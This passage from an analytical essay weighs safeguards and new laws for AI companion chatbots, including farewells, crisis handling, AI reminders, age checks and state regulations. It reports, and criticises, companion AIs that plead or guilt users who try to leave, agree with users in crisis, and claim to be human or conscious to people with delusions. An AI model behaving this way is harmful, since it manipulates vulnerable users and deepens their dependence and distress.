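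Replika's clean record on active suicidal thoughts suggests that a company can handle a danger well when it has decided to look for it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment in which companion apps did much worse. Researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five apps, and more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky.

Juneja and Lomidze repeated their test on Character.AI, where 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful. They chose two popular, neutral characters, a boyfriend and an "arranged girlfriend", and avoided ones with names such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully", which might have inflated the rate. This made sense for comparing the two apps, but it left the riskiest characters untested. Those characters would not necessarily fail every scenario more often, since the harm in this test came mostly from agreement and a hostile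 character agrees less. None of the nine simulated users had psychosis, so the test also provides little evidence about someone like Adam Hourican.

### Letting people leave

A company can have its model answer every goodbye with a short, kind farewell, or check replies to goodbyes and replace any that plead. Flourish already operates without manipulative farewells. In the experiment with Jessie, most people who got a kind farewell left, which is direct evidence that the measure lets people leave when they say they want to. It is unknown whether they also sleep better or feel less dependent after six months.

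With this measure, the company loses a minute or so of conversation and the story loses a little drama. An app could preserve the drama by adding a goodnight button outside the story that ends the chat without a reply. A woman who enjoys Adrian's jealousy could then keep it in the story and still end the chat when she wants to go to bed.

### Limiting what a script may contain

Companies could test what a character writes in simulated conversations, like those of Juneja and Lomidze, before recommending the character to users. This would work better than rejecting scripts that call for threats or possessiveness, because a script as short as "cold mafia husband" would pass most filters. A small share of characters accounts for most use, so a company could start with a few thousand of the most popular.

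A company could also make all its characters seek a relationship with users less strongly, which should reduce attachment. The best evidence for this is a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Models that sought a relationship more strongly raised every measure of attachment, including how far people relied on the AI and how well they felt it understood them.

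This protection may do less to limit how much users confide. Participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68.2 out of 100 across all versions of the model, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. The researchers point out that growing attachment is not necessarily bad, since affection between people often deepens after the novelty wears off. A rule that made every character cool and distant would deprive many users of something they value to protect a smaller number.

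### Breaking character in a crisis

Apps commonly scan users' messages for signs of suicide or self-harm. When they find one, they can replace the character's reply with a plain message and a crisis line number. Of the 79 replies in the Replika test that changed the subject or set a boundary, GPT-5 labeled only one harmful. This is partly true by definition, because a refusal seldom contains anything dangerous. The labels also don't show what a real person would have done after reading the reply.

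Suicide risk is hard to detect when a user doesn't mention suicide explicitly, as in Sewell Setzer's last messages about coming home. Fiction can also cause false alarms, because a user playing a dying knight may write a convincing farewell to the world.

An abrupt refusal can also hurt. If the woman tells Adrian at two in the morning that she can't see the point of going on, and he replies only with a crisis line number in a tone she doesn't recognize, she may feel that she has driven away the last one who would listen. She may also learn not to mention it again. The grief of people who lost Soulmate or the old Replika makes this plausible, but they lost a companion for good, and there seems to be no study of how a single refusal affects an attached user.

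A gentler design would drop the jealousy and the story but keep the conversation open. It would tell the user plainly that it is software, explain why its tone has changed, and help them reach a person. Claude did something close to this in the five-model delusion test, when it paused, denied being Anima and apologised. Oregon's law takes a similar approach. It requires companies to use clinical best practice in deciding how a companion responds when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a crisis number (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*).

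A chatbot may not need to break character in some situations. When the simulated incel ignored a request to stop during sexual role-play, Replika stayed in character and answered, "This isn't what I want." That reply sets a clear limit within the story, but it would be a poor choice for a user who already believes the character can suffer.

### Reminders that the character is a machine

Reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot is the most popular measure with lawmakers, but perhaps the least promising for people who already know. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo. They note that several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots are well aware that they aren't talking to a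 human, and are attached anyway.

Knowing that a chatbot is an AI may strengthen a user's attachment to it. People often confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or tell people they know, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. By this argument, a notice saying "This is an AI" reminds users of one reason they confide in it.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could do harm. Some users are grateful for a companion's support but sad that it isn't human, and a reminder when they are lonely can deepen that sadness. They warn that, in the worst case, it might encourage a suicidal person to think of leaving this world to join the character. Their argument isn't based on a trial, and they call for research on when to send reminders and when to withhold them.

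Some users don't know that they are talking to an AI, or stop knowing it, as Hourican did with Ani. Thongbue Wongbandue's chat carried an AI notice, but he still believed Big sis Billie was real. For such users, what the character claims probably matters more than an on-screen label. Washington's law seems better in this respect than a notice alone, because it requires measures to stop a chatbot from contradicting the disclosure.

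The timing of reminders also matters. California currently requires a reminder every three hours for users a company knows to be minors. A minor who talks to a character for five hours in one night would see only one, three hours in.

### Limits on time

Psychiatrists have suggested protecting sleep more directly. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that apps detect unusually intense use and respond with break prompts, "sleep nudges" and a quick route to human help if the user seems to be in danger. The reasoning is sound, given how little some patients in published case reports had slept, but nobody has published a trial of these measures on a companion app.

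A fixed time limit is a cruder protection. From July 2027, California will cap children at one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. The daily cap covers all of one company's companions together, but a teenager who reaches it can switch to another company's app. A timer could also abruptly cut someone off during a crisis, so any limit needs an exception for crises.

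For adults, a limit that the user sets herself seems the most defensible. If the woman decides at noon that Adrian should stop chatting at eleven that night, the app is enforcing her own wish. She could switch the limit off at 10:59, so an app might reasonably delay that change until the next day.

### Checking ages

Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. How well such a limit works depends on how reliably the service checks users' ages, and a box that users tick to say they are over 18 stops almost nobody.

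*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how California's age checks will work. A phone's operating system asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account, then gives each app an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, but not the user's name or birthday. This protects privacy, although a child using a parent's phone would pass as an adult. When someone uses a chatbot through a web browser, the company may not receive an age bracket and would then need another method. Draft rules would allow it to estimate age from a face, check an identity document, or use cryptography to confirm that someone is an adult without revealing anything else.

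Linthicum and six co-authors also favour device-level checks in their Stanford workshop report, but acknowledge that no trusted third-party system yet exists to run them at scale. Until one does, an adult may have to show an identity document to the same company that stores her sexual conversations. To limit this privacy risk, New York's new law requires companies to offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must also normally delete the data immediately after the check.

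Even a perfect age check would miss many vulnerable users, because it can't detect illness, bereavement or isolation. Hourican was in his fifties and Wongbandue was 76.

### Noticing a pattern over time

Software that follows a user over weeks could in principle identify vulnerable users. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether openly available models could recognise 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance in donated chats. At least one set-up worked satisfactorily for 12 of the behaviours. The researchers ran the models on their own machines, so a company could presumably do the same without sending anyone's chats elsewhere.

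Looking at patterns makes sense because the signs are scattered. Only 9.8% of users' messages contained any of the behaviours, and most of those messages were harmless on their own. "I'd rather talk to you than go out" may mean nothing once, but it may matter a lot if a user writes it every weekend for months. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want apps to respond more strongly as a pattern builds. An app might first have the character ask about the user's friends, and save the crisis message for much later.

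The data provide little evidence on whether software can detect a decline over months. Among users whose chats had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours. Several behaviours also appeared in so few people that the researchers aren't sure the results would hold for others.

Protections that track a user's emotional state involve surveillance. A record of when someone is loneliest and what calms her down would help an app protect her, but it would also help the app sell her a subscription at the right moment. A company that keeps such a record needs a rule against using it for anything but safety, and someone outside the company who can check that the rule is followed.

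### What the laws require of a character

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Only those of New York, California and Hawaii are in force in December 2026, and the rest start in 2027. All twelve require a notice that the user is talking to AI and a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Their other requirements differ a great deal, and whether Adrian would be legal depends on them.

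| Law | Starts | For any user | Extra rules for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | November 2025 | Regular AI notices, crisis referral | None |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | AI notice if a reasonable person could be misled, crisis referral | Break reminders every three hours, limits on sexual content |
| Washington | January 2027 | AI notice at the start and every three hours, no claiming to be human, crisis referral | Hourly notices, no romance, no guilt at goodbyes, no urging the user to withdraw from family |
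| Oregon | January 2027 | AI notice if a reasonable person could be misled, crisis referral with follow-up | No claims of sentience, no simulated dependence or romance, no guilt at goodbyes |
| New York, 2026 law | January 2027 | Age check before a user can have the restricted features | No human characters, emotional appeals, flattery or encouragement of secrecy |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Age check, or the child protections for everyone | No romance or claims of emotion, no discouraging breaks, memory and notifications off by default |

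Even if the woman who talks to Adrian lives in one of these four states, none of the laws in the table stops the app from sending her the message "You always leave when I need you." The rules against guilt-inducing farewells in Washington and Oregon protect only minors, and she is an adult. The app can also make Adrian as jealous as it likes, as long as it carries a notice and responds to talk of suicide. An adult with psychosis gets much the same protection.

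New York's new law goes furthest in restricting companions for minors. Its text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features. A companion may not suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, is alive or has human emotions. It also may not imply a personal relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals or flatter the user. These restrictions would certainly rule out Adrian, but read literally, they would also rule out a friendly pirate character who helps a twelve-year-old write a story.

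One clause forbids a companion to use what a minor said about her health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session. This stops a character from exploiting an old confession, but it also seems to stop the software from detecting that a girl has mentioned skipping meals every day for two weeks. Adam's Law in California, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), handles this better. It turns off memory of past conversations by default for children but exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

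Adam's Law also has gaps. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, it deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, but most of the replacement rules start six months later. California may therefore have weaker protections for children in the first half of 2027 than it has today. The law requires independent audits, the first by 2029, but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. This exemption probably covers most companies that specialise in AI companions. A company may also write a single risk assessment for a "comparable set" of chatbots, and the law doesn't specify whether a possessive boyfriend persona and a tutor on the same model are comparable.

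The European Union's AI Act is broader because it protects adults as well. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Persuading a man with schizophrenia to stop his medication might meet that threshold, but twenty minutes of lost sleep probably would not. The ban covers a system's effect as well as its aim, which should help when nobody scripted the manipulation. However, the Act uses the phrase "purposefully manipulative", so a company could argue that unscripted manipulation was not purposeful.

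China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like interactive services in December 2025 that dealt with companions more specifically than either. They would bar emotional manipulation and stop services from obstructing a user who wants to leave. They also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a human to take over the conversation when a user talks of suicide. The human takeover, which would require someone to read the chat, is the most ambitious safeguard in any of these texts.

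### Enforcement

Italy used privacy law to take the best-known regulatory action against a companion app. Its data protection authority blocked Replika from using Italians' data in February 2023 and fined its developer, Luka, €5 million in 2025. The authority objected that Luka lacked a proper legal basis for using the data and had no effective age check. The case was simpler because the authority did not have to decide whether Replika manipulated anyone, but that harder question remains open.

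New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day under the state's 2025 law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Under the state's new law, the maximum is $25,000 per violation. Californians can sue for at least $1,000 per violation of SB 243. Adam's Law will let children and parents sue for actual harm, but a claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress, so a child who only felt guilty every night would have no case. So far, states have mostly relied on older consumer law, as in the suit that eight of them brought against OpenAI in October, described in Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

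These laws are also poorly suited to characters written by users. They place duties on the company that offers the chatbot, which is reasonable because the company runs the model. But a user can publish another character like Adrian in ten minutes, so a regulator who waits for complaints will not keep up.

### The case against heavy restriction

Most countries let adults make many choices that are bad for them. Someone who knows that Adrian is software, likes him to act jealous and still gets to work on time has a good claim to be left alone. Participants in the Stanford workshop could not agree on how far companies should restrict erotic role-play between adults and their companions, or on where protection becomes paternalism. I think they disagreed partly because they had different users in mind.

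Privacy is a strong objection to these safeguards because they need personal information. An app can't exclude children without checking adults' ages, and it can't detect a crisis without reading intimate messages. According to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), companies in New York must either remove the restricted features or establish that the person who wants them is an adult. An adult who won't provide proof of age may therefore get the children's version.

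Restrictions on characters also restrict fiction. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* cites research suggesting that role-play with AI can help people express emotion, rehearse social situations and try out possible selves. A sixteen-year-old who wants to practise telling a controlling boyfriend to back off needs a character who behaves like one, which New York's law wouldn't allow. Gluck notes that Oregon's limits on what a companion may express could raise First Amendment problems. New York's limits are wider.

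Vague wording makes this worse. Levy reports Gluck's concern that several of New York's categories don't make clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins. "Well done, that was a hard problem" could be encouragement or flattery, and a company facing $25,000 per violation will probably remove both. The Business Council, the state's main business lobby, made a similar complaint about an earlier draft in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that it would cover educational and general-purpose tools and in effect ban minors from using them. A lobby has reasons to exaggerate, but the ban on "personal opinions" does apply to much more than companions.

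Protections can also take away something users rely on. Some Replika users say the app helped stop them from killing themselves, and a housebound man may have no one else to talk to in the evening. If a new rule makes his companion curt or shuts it down, he might switch to an unfiltered model on his own computer, where nobody checks for a crisis, instead of calling a friend.

These objections are serious for identity checks, bans on whole types of character and sudden withdrawals, but they have little force against a rule that a character must accept a goodbye, or one that it must not tell a frightened man that it is conscious and that people are coming to kill him. Neither rule requires knowing a user's age. An adult who wants a character to beg her to stay could still ask for it, provided she can say goodnight outside the story and the begging then stops.
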